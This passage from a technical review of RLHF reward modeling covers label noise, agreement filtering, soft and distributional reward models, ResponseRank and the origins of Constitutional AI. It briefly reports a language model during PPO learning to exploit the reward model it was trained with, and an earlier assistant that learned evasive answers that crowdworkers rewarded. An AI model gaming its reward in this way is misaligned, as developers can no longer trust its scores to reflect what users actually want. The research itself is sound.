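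Wang, Zheng and colleagues then sorted the training data by strength, divided it into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models at about chance. The other six all helped, but the highest tenth was not the best of them. Each tenth was the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain that result. The loss on the strongest pairs fell rapidly to zero, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the model was learning surface patterns. A very strict filter may therefore do harm by keeping only easy comparisons, even where data is plentiful.

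This is some of the clearest evidence that certain labels train a model to prefer the worse response, but it doesn't support dropping them. When the team reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, accuracy on the validation set improved, so those pairs contained useful information. The team's remedies were to flip or soften the suspect labels.

The remedies' results depended on which labels were used for testing. Reward models trained without flipping or softening labels reached the highest accuracy on the original validation labels. The corrected models were steadier and did better overall on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the uncorrected models had fitted the noise in the original labels. It could also mean that the corrected models had moved towards GPT-4's preferences and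 away from the annotators'.

GPT-4 also judged the language models trained with these reward models. On harmful prompts, the model trained with the lowest tenth of labels flipped beat the one trained the ordinary way 66% of the time and lost 10% of the time. On ordinary requests for help, it won 20% and lost 20%. The gain appeared only on harmful prompts, where people might be expected to agree on the better response.

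All three of these studies use a model's confidence as a proxy for human agreement instead of counting annotators' votes. A reward model learns the common pattern in its training data, so it can be confident that a detailed answer is better than a short one even on a prompt where annotators would split. Its confidence then can't distinguish a sincere minority preference for the short answer from a labeling mistake.

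### Filters that count human votes

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use annotators' votes to filter data, requiring the three closest labels to be within two points of each other. *HelpSteer2* applied this limit to helpfulness scores from 0 to 4 and removed both responses to a prompt if the scores for either one exceeded it. This last step removed about 10% of the samples.

Earlier steps removed far more annotations. In total, about half never reached the published dataset, partly because the vendor deleted the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Deleting their work filters people by agreement, and could exclude someone with unusual but stable tastes.

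Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 in the first annotations. It rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping only the three closest scores, and to 0.791 after the final filter. But deleting disagreement always raises agreement, so these figures don't show that the filter made a better reward model. The comparison of reward models in *HelpSteer2* doesn't show this either. The same Llama 3 70B base model scored 88.8 on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons, after training on HelpSteer2, and 73.9 after training on HH-RLHF. The two datasets have different prompts and responses, so the filter is only one of many possible causes of the difference.

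*HelpSteer2-Preference* applied the rule to direct preferences and tested it. The two-point limit removed 10% of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues then dropped those whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the remainder, leaving 7,118. Their stated reason was to avoid training on comparisons where annotators give no confident estimate of the true preference.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
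|---|---|
| Both filters applied | 93.7 |
| Comparisons with a spread above two points put back | 92.7 |
| Those comparisons put back, and all labels used instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset beats a larger, noisier one, but their result favours the filter only slightly. They picked the learning rate and checkpoint for each row by its RewardBench score, so every figure partly reflects luck. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, under half a percent of the data, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, which they described as not very different. The drop from 92.7 to 92.3 is the same size. About half of the one-point drop in the second row came from maths and coding questions, even though HelpSteer2's prompts exclude code.

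The test also didn't restore the comparisons removed by the larger of the two filters. These are the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as a two-to-one split of −1, −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues multiplied each comparison's loss by the strength of the overall preference, so restoring comparisons with a strength of zero would have changed nothing. A fair test would have needed another way to label them, such as a majority vote.

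*HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the two-point rule without repeating the test. It excludes comparisons with a wide spread on the grounds that either the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important. The filter therefore removes differences in taste along with errors. It also removes any comparison that even one annotator marked as having no valid response.

The filter in *Omni-Reward* can't show whether training only on agreed labels works, because Jin and colleagues removed the 15% of items with conflicting preferences from their benchmark, not their training data. Their training set combines 248,000 pairs from existing datasets with 69,000 new ones. For each new pair, GPT-4o described what a user might want and chose the response that fitted, three smaller models checked the choice, and votes by AI models decided whether to keep the pair.

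## The case for training on every label

An agreement filter discards labels that annotators were paid to give. Whether this is wasteful depends on how useful a dissenting label is, what else the money could have bought, and whether a reward model can learn things from contested comparisons that it can't learn from the rest.

### A split vote sets the size of the gap

Suppose n annotators judge a comparison and k of them choose A. Write Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B). All-label training adds up the loss over the n labels:

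$$L(\Delta) = -k \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (n-k) \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this loss is nσ(Δ) − k. It is negative while the predicted probability of A is below k/n and positive once it is above, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal:

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \Delta = \ln \frac{k}{n-k}$$

A three-to-one vote gives the gap of 1.10 from the necklace example, and an even split gives a gap of zero. If all n annotators choose A, the slope is negative everywhere, so the loss has no lowest point. Training on that comparison alone would widen the gap forever, but more and more slowly, because the push from each label shrinks as the gap grows and is below 0.007 at a gap of 5.

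In practice one set of parameters scores every response, so votes on similar comparisons limit each other's gaps. Agreed-only training weakens that limit, and if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, we can calculate by how much. Let p be the chance that an annotator prefers A. Four annotators all choose A with probability p⁴ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)⁴. Among comparisons that pass a unanimity filter, the log-odds of a label for A are therefore

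$$\ln \frac{p^4}{(1-p)^4} = 4 \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is four times the true gap. If 75% of people prefer A, the filtered labels favour A by 81 to 1, and the reward model learns a preference of about 99%.

Multiplying every gap by four matters less than it seems to. It leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so reward-model accuracy needn't suffer. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty τ by four, so a developer could compensate by raising τ. But this works only if annotators share one set of preferences, and it doesn't recover the information in the discarded labels.

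In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) calculated how much information is lost when a majority vote replaces the separate labels. In their model, m annotators label each example independently, all using the same underlying scores, and a logistic regression learns from either all the labels or the majority labels. As m grows, the variance of the estimated decision rule falls in proportion to 1/m with all labels but only 1/√m with majority labels. With many annotators, the result of a vote is almost certain unless people are almost evenly divided, so only the closest examples still give the regression useful information. Majority labels also inflate the learned scores by a factor that grows with √m.

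The advantage of using all labels depends on having the right model of how people choose. If the logistic curve is wrong, the variance with all labels stops shrinking as annotators are added, while the variance with majority labels keeps falling at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to clean data when nobody can model the labelling process well, which is arguably the situation with chat preferences. Even their robust result assumes that annotators judge by the same criteria and differ only in how reliably they apply them, so it doesn't cover a group in which some people want detail and others want brevity.

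They tested the theory on photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels for each of 108 images. Training on all labels gave lower classification error and better-calibrated probabilities than training on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each, the two methods did about equally well because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Training on all labels did better on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement. Preference data has far more disagreement than CIFAR-10H, so the choice of method should matter more there.

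The benefit also depends on how noisy the labels are. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) simulated annotators on 12 standard datasets and trained decision trees on five labels per example. When each annotator was right 60% of the time, keeping split votes as weighted copies of the example never did worse than using the majority label and usually did better. The advantage disappeared when each annotator was right 80% of the time.

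### What 3,000 labels can buy

The previous section left open whether it is better to use 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time to label 3,000 comparisons once, or to get 370 unanimous comparisons with far fewer errors. A rule of thumb for comparing the two is that N labels with error rate e are about as useful as N(1 − 2e)² labels without errors.

The rule holds because a wrong label pushes the scores in the opposite direction from a correct one. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the average push shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2e, while the random variation around it stays about the same size. The number of labels needed to average out that variation grows with the inverse square of the average push.

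Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimisation. To guarantee a given quality of language model, their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. The proof assumes that

- labels flip at random, at one known rate for all comparisons;
- the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model before any flips;
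- the language model's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and the starting model's responses cover those features well;
- the training loss corrects for the flips, by subtracting a share of the loss for the opposite label.

The result is an upper bound, so fewer labels might be enough. Applying it to annotators who are right 70% of the time also assumes that every minority choice is an accidental flip. Each entry in the table is therefore a rough estimate of how many error-free labels 3,000 real ones are worth.

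| Chance that each annotator is right | Pairwise agreement | 3,000 comparisons, one label each | 1,000 comparisons, majority of three | 1,000 comparisons, unanimous ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 120 | 88 | 83 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 480 | 323 | 270 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 1,080 | 627 | 488 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 1,920 | 891 | 726 |

Single labels do better in every row, and this holds algebraically for any accuracy between 50% and 100%. Their advantage is largest when annotators are accurate, because second and third labels then mostly repeat the first.

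If all comparisons are equally hard and A and B are equally common, (1 − 2e)² equals Cohen's kappa, so N labels are worth about as much as N times kappa perfect labels. The InstructGPT labellers' 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, which would make each of their labels worth a little under half of a perfect one.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half of them and guess on the other half, which keeps average accuracy at 70%. If the rule is stretched to cover this case, single labels are still worth 480, but unanimous labels (270) now beat majority labels (223), because the filter removes three quarters of the comparisons on which annotators guess, while a majority vote keeps them all. Uneven difficulty therefore favours filtering over voting, but not over labelling more comparisons.

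*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared two ways of using 12,000 labels, either labelling 12,000 examples once or labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. The tasks were detecting offensive language, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and answering questions about news articles. Models trained on single labels scored higher in all 11 combinations of task and model, by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points per task. These weren't preference tasks, and the study tested majority voting rather than a unanimity filter, but the filter would have left even fewer examples.

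In a third plan, Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the highest training loss. Average scores rose by another 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs on most of the tasks. Choosing the 1,000 examples at random instead lowered the scores. For preference data, the same approach would collect extra labels where a trained reward model has high loss on the first label, as with the "That's a tough one" response, and skip comparisons where a second annotator would probably agree with the first.

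### When repeated labels are the better purchase

The calculation assumes that new comparisons cost nothing. If preparing one costs about as much as a label, a majority vote of three labels at 70% accuracy does as well as single labels on the same budget. Unanimity filtering breaks even when a comparison costs about twice as much as a label. Generating two chatbot responses is usually far cheaper than having a person read them, but prompts written by doctors or lawyers could easily cost more than twice as much as a label. Sheng and colleagues ran simulations in which an example cost three times as much as a label and annotators were 60% accurate. Five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

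Unlabelled comparisons can also run out. With a pool of 1,500 unlabelled examples, an algorithm in *ActiveLab (2023)* that could relabel old examples as well as label new ones did at least as well as one that only labelled new ones. Relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. The two algorithms also chose their examples differently, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

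Repeated labels sometimes give better results even when new examples are free, which the rule of thumb doesn't predict. On a mushroom-classification dataset, with annotators who were right 60% of the time, Sheng and colleagues got better results from relabelling 100 examples than from labelling new ones. With 80% accuracy and 50 starting examples, labelling new ones worked better. Relabelling probably helped because decision trees fit individual labels closely and so average out errors poorly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data (2017)* likewise recommends giving many examples one label each only if annotators' quality is above a threshold. Large reward models can memorise labels too, so the rule probably favours noisy single labels too much when a developer trains for many passes over the same data.

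The choice changes again if a developer already has three labels per comparison, as in the HelpSteer datasets. For 1,000 such comparisons at 70% accuracy, the rule gives a value of 160 for keeping one label each, 270 for keeping only the unanimous comparisons, and 323 for using majority labels. Keeping all three labels separate could give up to 480, the same as one label on each of 3,000 comparisons. This is because, in the theory of Cheng and colleagues, a second label on an existing comparison reduces variance as much as a label on a new one. That equivalence holds only if their model of how people choose is right. New comparisons also expose the reward model to more kinds of prompts and responses, a benefit which their theory leaves out.

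A developer can also keep every label and correct the loss for labeling errors. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. By the rule, these are equivalent to only 400 clean labels. The average reward was 0.78 out of 1 with an ordinary reward model and PPO, 0.94 with the corrected loss, and 0.99 with no flips. However, the task was easy, and the experimenters knew the flip rate because they had set it.

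### What close comparisons can teach

Gooding and Mansoor argue that correctly labelled comparisons are not all equally useful, because agreement largely reflects the gap in quality between the two responses. In one of their examples, all 22 annotators rejected a summary of a post about dating a married man, which had turned the friends' disapproval into "This is not what friends see when they look at me". A reward model could get this comparison right by learning to penalise garbled sentences. In their view, mistakes in grammar are easy to label, tone and conciseness are harder, and human judgement is most useful on matters such as factual accuracy. If so, a filter that maximises agreement would mostly keep comparisons that teach the model what it could have learned elsewhere.

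A reward model also learns from close comparisons how to weigh one quality against another. Suppose people care about accuracy and brevity. If response A is both more accurate and shorter, nearly everyone chooses it, and a reward model that gives any positive weight to both qualities will predict that choice. If A is more accurate but three times as long, the vote depends on how much accuracy people will give up for brevity. Discarding comparisons with split votes removes the evidence about how to weigh the two qualities.

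The mathematics supports this, with one qualification. If a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of features φ, the information that one label carries about the weights is

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_A - \phi_B)(\phi_A - \phi_B)^{\top}$$

The first factor is largest for near-even comparisons. The rest depends on how much the responses differ, and is zero if their features are identical. The two necklace answers differ greatly in length and detail, so an even split between them would be informative. The two HH-RLHF responses that just ask what the user has in mind would also split annotators, but a label on them would add almost no information. An agreement filter would drop both comparisons.

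Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the benefit of seeking out close calls. They gave 100 items hidden true scores and favored pairs with a large p(1 − p), where p is the probability, estimated from earlier results, that one item beats the other. This method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model given random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the scores better. The simulated judges always responded to the true scores, with some randomness, so close calls were informative by design. They would be much less informative if tired annotators were guessing between two similar essays.

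The main objection is that some comparisons may be too hard for the reward model to learn. Suppose two mathematical proofs look equally good, but one contains a subtle error. If the reward model can't follow the argument, the label is effectively random to it. Training can still lower the loss, either by memorising the answer or by relying on an irrelevant feature, such as which proof is longer, and what the model learns then carries over to other prompts.

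The evidence for this objection is mixed. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was the least accurate. Models trained on the HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength also performed poorly, but reversing the labels helped, so incorrect labels were more of a problem there than difficult comparisons.

Human disagreement is also a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Expert mathematicians might all agree about the flawed proof, so an agreement filter would keep it. The same filter would drop the necklace answers, although a reward model can easily detect the difference in length that people disagree about. A more direct test of difficulty is whether a reward model trained on other comparisons can predict the label. That test doesn't separate hard comparisons from mislabelled ones, and its results would depend on the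 model, since a comparison that a small reward model gets wrong may be useful to a larger one.

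## The case for teaching the reward model how divided annotators are

A reward model trained on every label still gives each response a single score. That score doesn't show whether people would disagree about the response, so reinforcement learning treats a divisive response like any other with the same score. Some researchers therefore want reward models to learn how divided people are, as well as which response they prefer. A developer could then leave divisive prompts out of reinforcement learning, or train the language model to handle them in a set way, for example by asking the user what they meant.

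Teaching the reward model how divided annotators are depends on their disagreement reflecting more than carelessness. If most disagreements were slips, the model would be learning where annotators tend to misclick. Zhang and colleagues read comparisons that divided annotators and concluded that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences.

### Soft labels and their limits

The simplest way to teach a reward model how divided annotators are is to train it on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general argument for soft labels. A classifier already outputs a probability for each possible answer, but developers usually collapse the annotators' answers into one and train the classifier towards that. Training it towards the annotators' actual distribution gives it a target in the same form as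 its output.

The usual Bradley–Terry loss for preference data already accepts soft labels as targets. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set each soft label to the share of annotators who preferred a given response, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. They discarded comparisons with a soft label of exactly 0.5, so even their soft-label models never trained on evenly split comparisons.

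They object to soft labels mainly because a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. The gap is therefore small whether annotators are indifferent or have strong, opposing preferences, though a language model should behave differently in the two cases.

Soft labels also have no consistent effect on accuracy. On RewardBench, 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels, while 8-billion-parameter models scored 72.6% with soft labels and 69.0% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, soft labels were slightly behind at 1 billion parameters (72.2% against 73.5%) and ahead at 8 billion (87.1% against 85.1%). Chance could explain differences of this size, since when *ResponseRank* trained the same kind of model on MultiPref 30 times, the RewardBench scores had a standard deviation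 of 2.3 points.

Soft labels should improve predicted probabilities most, but the results there are mixed too. Fang and colleagues measured the average squared error of the probabilities on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. For the 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the error was 0.234 with soft labels and 0.275 with majority labels. The majority-label model did worse than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25. With HelpSteer2, soft labels had the higher error, at 0.248 compared with 0.235 for majority labels.

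### Large gaps on divided comparisons

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses very different scores when annotators agree on which is better, and similar scores when they don't. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models built on Llama 3 8B do this, using 500 held-out comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models separated the scores about as widely on divided comparisons as on agreed ones, even after training on all labels.

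Training on all labels made the models less confident on every type of comparison. On MultiPref, the average probability of the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67, as already mentioned, but it also fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on comparisons that most annotators had called a tie. So the reward model became less confident without learning much about which comparisons called for less confidence.

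A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, aggregated across annotators, showed the same problem. The average gap between the scores it gave the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie and 1.22 where they diverged. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for an agreed winner than to the figure for a tie. One likely reason is that such pairs differ in conspicuous ways, such as length or format, that the reward model has learned to weigh heavily.

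Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small gaps could identify divided comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided comparison has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

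### A mean and a spread for each response

Zhang and colleagues replaced the single score with a *distributional reward model*, which predicts a range of rewards for each response. Their main version outputs a mean μ, which represents how much people like the response on average, and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much their opinions differ.

For a pair of responses, the difference between the two rewards then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

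$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B$$

During training, the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, since people tend to judge similar responses similarly. The model divides the range of differences into five bands, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The bands for B mirror these. The area under the curve in each band is the predicted share of annotators giving that label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones.

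Suppose that the necklace answers have means 0.8 apart and that ρ is zero. The predicted labels depend heavily on the standard deviations.

| Label | Both standard deviations 1.0 | Both standard deviations 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 5% |
| A slightly better | 27% | 71% |
| Tie | 24% | 24% |
| B slightly better | 13% | 0.1% |
| B significantly better | 5% | under 0.1% |

The means are equally far apart in both columns, but in the first, almost one annotator in five prefers B. A Bradley–Terry model could express this disagreement only through the size of the gap between its rewards for A and B. Fitted to these choices without the ties, it would have a gap of about 1.2 for the first column and 6.5 for the second, as if A's advantage over B were much larger in the second. The graded labels matter here because a choice between A and B doesn't show how strongly each annotator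 felt.

To flag divided comparisons, Zhang and colleagues calculated

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treated low values as a sign of division. They tuned λ on 500 separate comparisons. If λ were 0.5, the first column would score −0.2 and the second 0.5.

They also built a version for HelpSteer2 that predicts how annotators' scores for a response will be distributed from 1 to 5 and flags responses likely to receive a 1 or a 5. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual annotators' labels that the reward model predicted correctly.

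| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Different models produced the two gains, and the one that did best on HelpSteer2 lost about two points of accuracy. The mean-and-deviation model kept its accuracy on both datasets, but its AUROC gain on HelpSteer2 was only 0.09.

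The gain also looks larger because the standard models scored below chance. With an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks an agreed comparison as more divided than a divided one 38% of the time. That might be good enough to flag the most divisive prompts in a large set for human review, but a developer who used it to drop comparisons automatically would make many mistakes.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent annotators who split into two groups with few scores in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators' scores often form such clusters, and tested a reward model that can predict several peaks. On Zhang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 data, the model predicted multiple peaks more often when annotators disagreed more.

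### Why votes alone can't fix the spread

Comparisons contain less information about σ than it might seem. If annotators only choose between A and B and the two rewards are independent, the probability of choosing A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A three-to-one vote fits a gap of 0.95 with both standard deviations at 1, and fits a gap of 1.91 with both at 2 equally well. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. When they trained such a model on soft labels, the predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that σ was partly repeating what μ already said.

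Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns only from which response annotators chose and ignores ties. On MultiPref, the earlier method had an AUROC of 0.549 and an accuracy of only 53.3%. Their own method did better, which may be partly because it fixes the scale by giving each label a set range of reward differences, such as 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference.

Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking whether each response's quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. The mean of its quality distribution must be 1, because half of the distribution lies above that point. The low threshold is two units below the mean, and a normal distribution has 84% of its area above the point one standard deviation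 below its mean, so σ is 2.

The training data had no such labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from AI models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref's preferences scored 82.9% on RewardBench when the extra labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model. Without the extra labels, a model that predicted a mean and deviation scored 78.3%, and one trained with soft-label Bradley–Terry scored 72.6%. But Skywork itself scored 93.1%, so the new model may have improved mainly by learning Skywork's judgements. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, because a reward model trained with labels from a weaker judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 83.1%, while the judge itself scored 81.7%. Even so, the experiment doesn't separate the value of knowing how much people differ from the value of extra information about quality.

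### Ranking comparisons by agreement

*ResponseRank* keeps one score per response and uses agreement to determine which gaps between scores should be larger. To measure agreement, it counts a clear preference as 1, a slight preference as 0.5 and a tie as 0. It then subtracts the total for one response from the total for the other and divides by the number of annotators. Four clear votes for the same response give an agreement of 1, and a three-to-one split of clear votes gives 0.5.

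The method sorts small groups of comparisons by this score, with the strongest agreement first, and adds a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end. Let s_1 to s_k be the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, in that order. Training maximises the probability of the order under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings:

$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

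The 1 in the denominator is the dummy entry. Because every comparison ranks above it, training pushes every gap above zero, so the reward model still learns which response won. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(s), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

If three comparisons with high, medium and low agreement have gaps of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the order has a probability of 0.138 and the loss is 1.98. Reversing the gaps, so that the largest is on the comparison with the least agreement, raises the loss to 3.43. The ordinary loss totals 1.17 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which comparison has which gap. Only the order of the agreement scores matters, so the developer needn't decide what gap a three-to-one vote should have.

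For the main test, *ResponseRank* trained Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref with 30 random seeds, each with a different train-test split. To imitate ordinary data collection, it took the direction of each preference from one randomly chosen annotator, but it took the agreement score from all four.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 52.6% |
| Ranked by agreement | 55.6% |
| Ranked by annotators' stated strength of preference | 53.2% |
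| Ranked at random | 47.7% |
| Ranked by how quickly annotators answered | 47.2% |

Ranking by agreement gained 3.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval for each of the two scores is about plus or minus one point. Trained on 70% of the comparisons, the method scored 53.1%, which matched Bradley–Terry trained on all of them. The random ranking did much worse than Bradley–Terry, so the benefit came from the agreement scores and not from the new loss alone.

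The same agreement scores made little difference when used as soft labels. *ResponseRank* turned a score of 0.5 into a target probability of 0.75 for the sampled annotator's choice, and a score of 1 into a probability of 1. Compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry, accuracy on MultiPref rose by 0.2 points (p = 0.179) and the RewardBench 2 score rose by 0.5 points (p = 0.314). Another version set the target from the annotators' average opinion, so a single dissenting label could no longer reverse which response the target favored. It gained 0.3 points on MultiPref (p = 0.057) and lost 0.4 on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.694). None of these changes is statistically significant.

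This is good evidence that how a developer uses agreement matters, because the soft-label and ranking models had the same votes. But *ResponseRank* doesn't produce a reward model that can identify divisive responses. Four slight preferences for A have an agreement score of 0.5, the same score as three clear preferences for A and one for B. It treats both as moderately strong preferences, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model could distinguish them.

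### The cost of measuring agreement

All these methods need several labels on at least some comparisons. The 30% saving in *ResponseRank* is in comparisons, not labels. If Bradley–Terry uses 1,000 comparisons with one label each, the agreement ranking uses 700 with four labels each, or 2,800 labels. The experiment didn't test whether the extra labels would have been more useful on new comparisons. They might not have been, since the Bradley–Terry model's score had stopped rising by the time it had 90% of the data.

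Measuring agreement on only a few comparisons saves money but loses much of the benefit. When about 75% of the agreement scores were missing, the gain on RewardBench 2 disappeared, although some of the gain on MultiPref remained. Noisy scores also hurt the method, which did worse than Bradley–Terry after the experimenters shuffled half of the agreement scores. Ranking only two comparisons at a time made the method much more resistant to noise, but the gain with clean scores was smaller.

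Stated preference strength and response time need only one annotator per comparison, but stated strength gave no significant improvement and response time made results worse. MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and rate separate qualities, which probably obscured any link between how quickly they answered and how strongly they preferred one response. Response time might work better with a simpler annotation form.

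A distributional reward model could spread the cost of collecting several labels per comparison, because once trained on those comparisons, it can estimate disagreement on new ones without further annotation. Zhang and colleagues give this as one argument for the model, but the usefulness of its estimates depends on that AUROC of around 0.6.

### Does the language model improve?

Nobody has yet shown at scale that a reward model with better information about disagreement produces a better language model. Zhang and colleagues left training on distributional rewards to future work, and *ResponseRank* did the same for large-scale RLHF of language models. *ResponseRank* relies on RewardBench 2 for its evidence, and one can infer little about the final model from differences of a few points on that benchmark.

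In a small test, Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO on 20,000 prompts. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model scored its responses to 500 other prompts. With majority labels, or with a mean and deviation learned from preferences alone, the scores soon fell as the language model learned to exploit the reward model it was trained with. Soft-label Bradley–Terry avoided this rapid decline, and the version with the extra quality labels did best.

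That is some evidence that soft labels help when it matters, during PPO training, though there may be a simpler explanation. Majority labels produce wider gaps between scores, which act like a smaller KL penalty. Fang and colleagues list only one penalty for their PPO runs, so a higher one might have protected the majority-label model too. When they used the reward models only to pick the best of up to 64 responses, where the width of the gaps can't matter, soft and majority labels performed similarly.

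They also tried using the predicted spread directly, by scoring each response at a low percentile of its distribution instead of at its mean. Suppose one response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At the 25th percentile, the responses score 0.33 and 0.67, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean. Lower percentiles led to better choices among the candidate responses, as measured by the larger reward model.

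The rule favours responses that few people would dislike over ones that many would love. This may suit a general-purpose assistant, but someone asking for a poem might prefer the riskier response. Predicting disagreement doesn't settle whose preferences the language model should follow. A developer who trains on a single number per response still has to choose how to weigh conflicting preferences.

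## The case for labels from an AI model

Human annotators decide for themselves how to weigh detail, brevity and caution, and the developer can learn how they did so only by studying the labels. With an AI labeller, the developer writes instructions for weighing these qualities, and one model applies those instructions to every comparison. AI labels also cost far less than human labels, and a developer who changes the instructions can relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. Whether RLAIF is a good choice depends on how well AI labels work for training a language model.

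### Written principles for harmlessness

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. Their previous assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted to train an assistant that would refuse such requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, the "constitution". One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

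In the first of two training stages, a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then went through four rounds of criticising its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewriting it. In one example, the first answer recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewrite refuses because this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

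The second stage was RLHF, except that a language model replaced people in labelling harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read the conversation, both responses and one randomly chosen principle, then answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. People still labelled helpfulness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons with AI labels and 135,296 with human labels, so people labelled more than two fifths of the data in the first RLAIF system.

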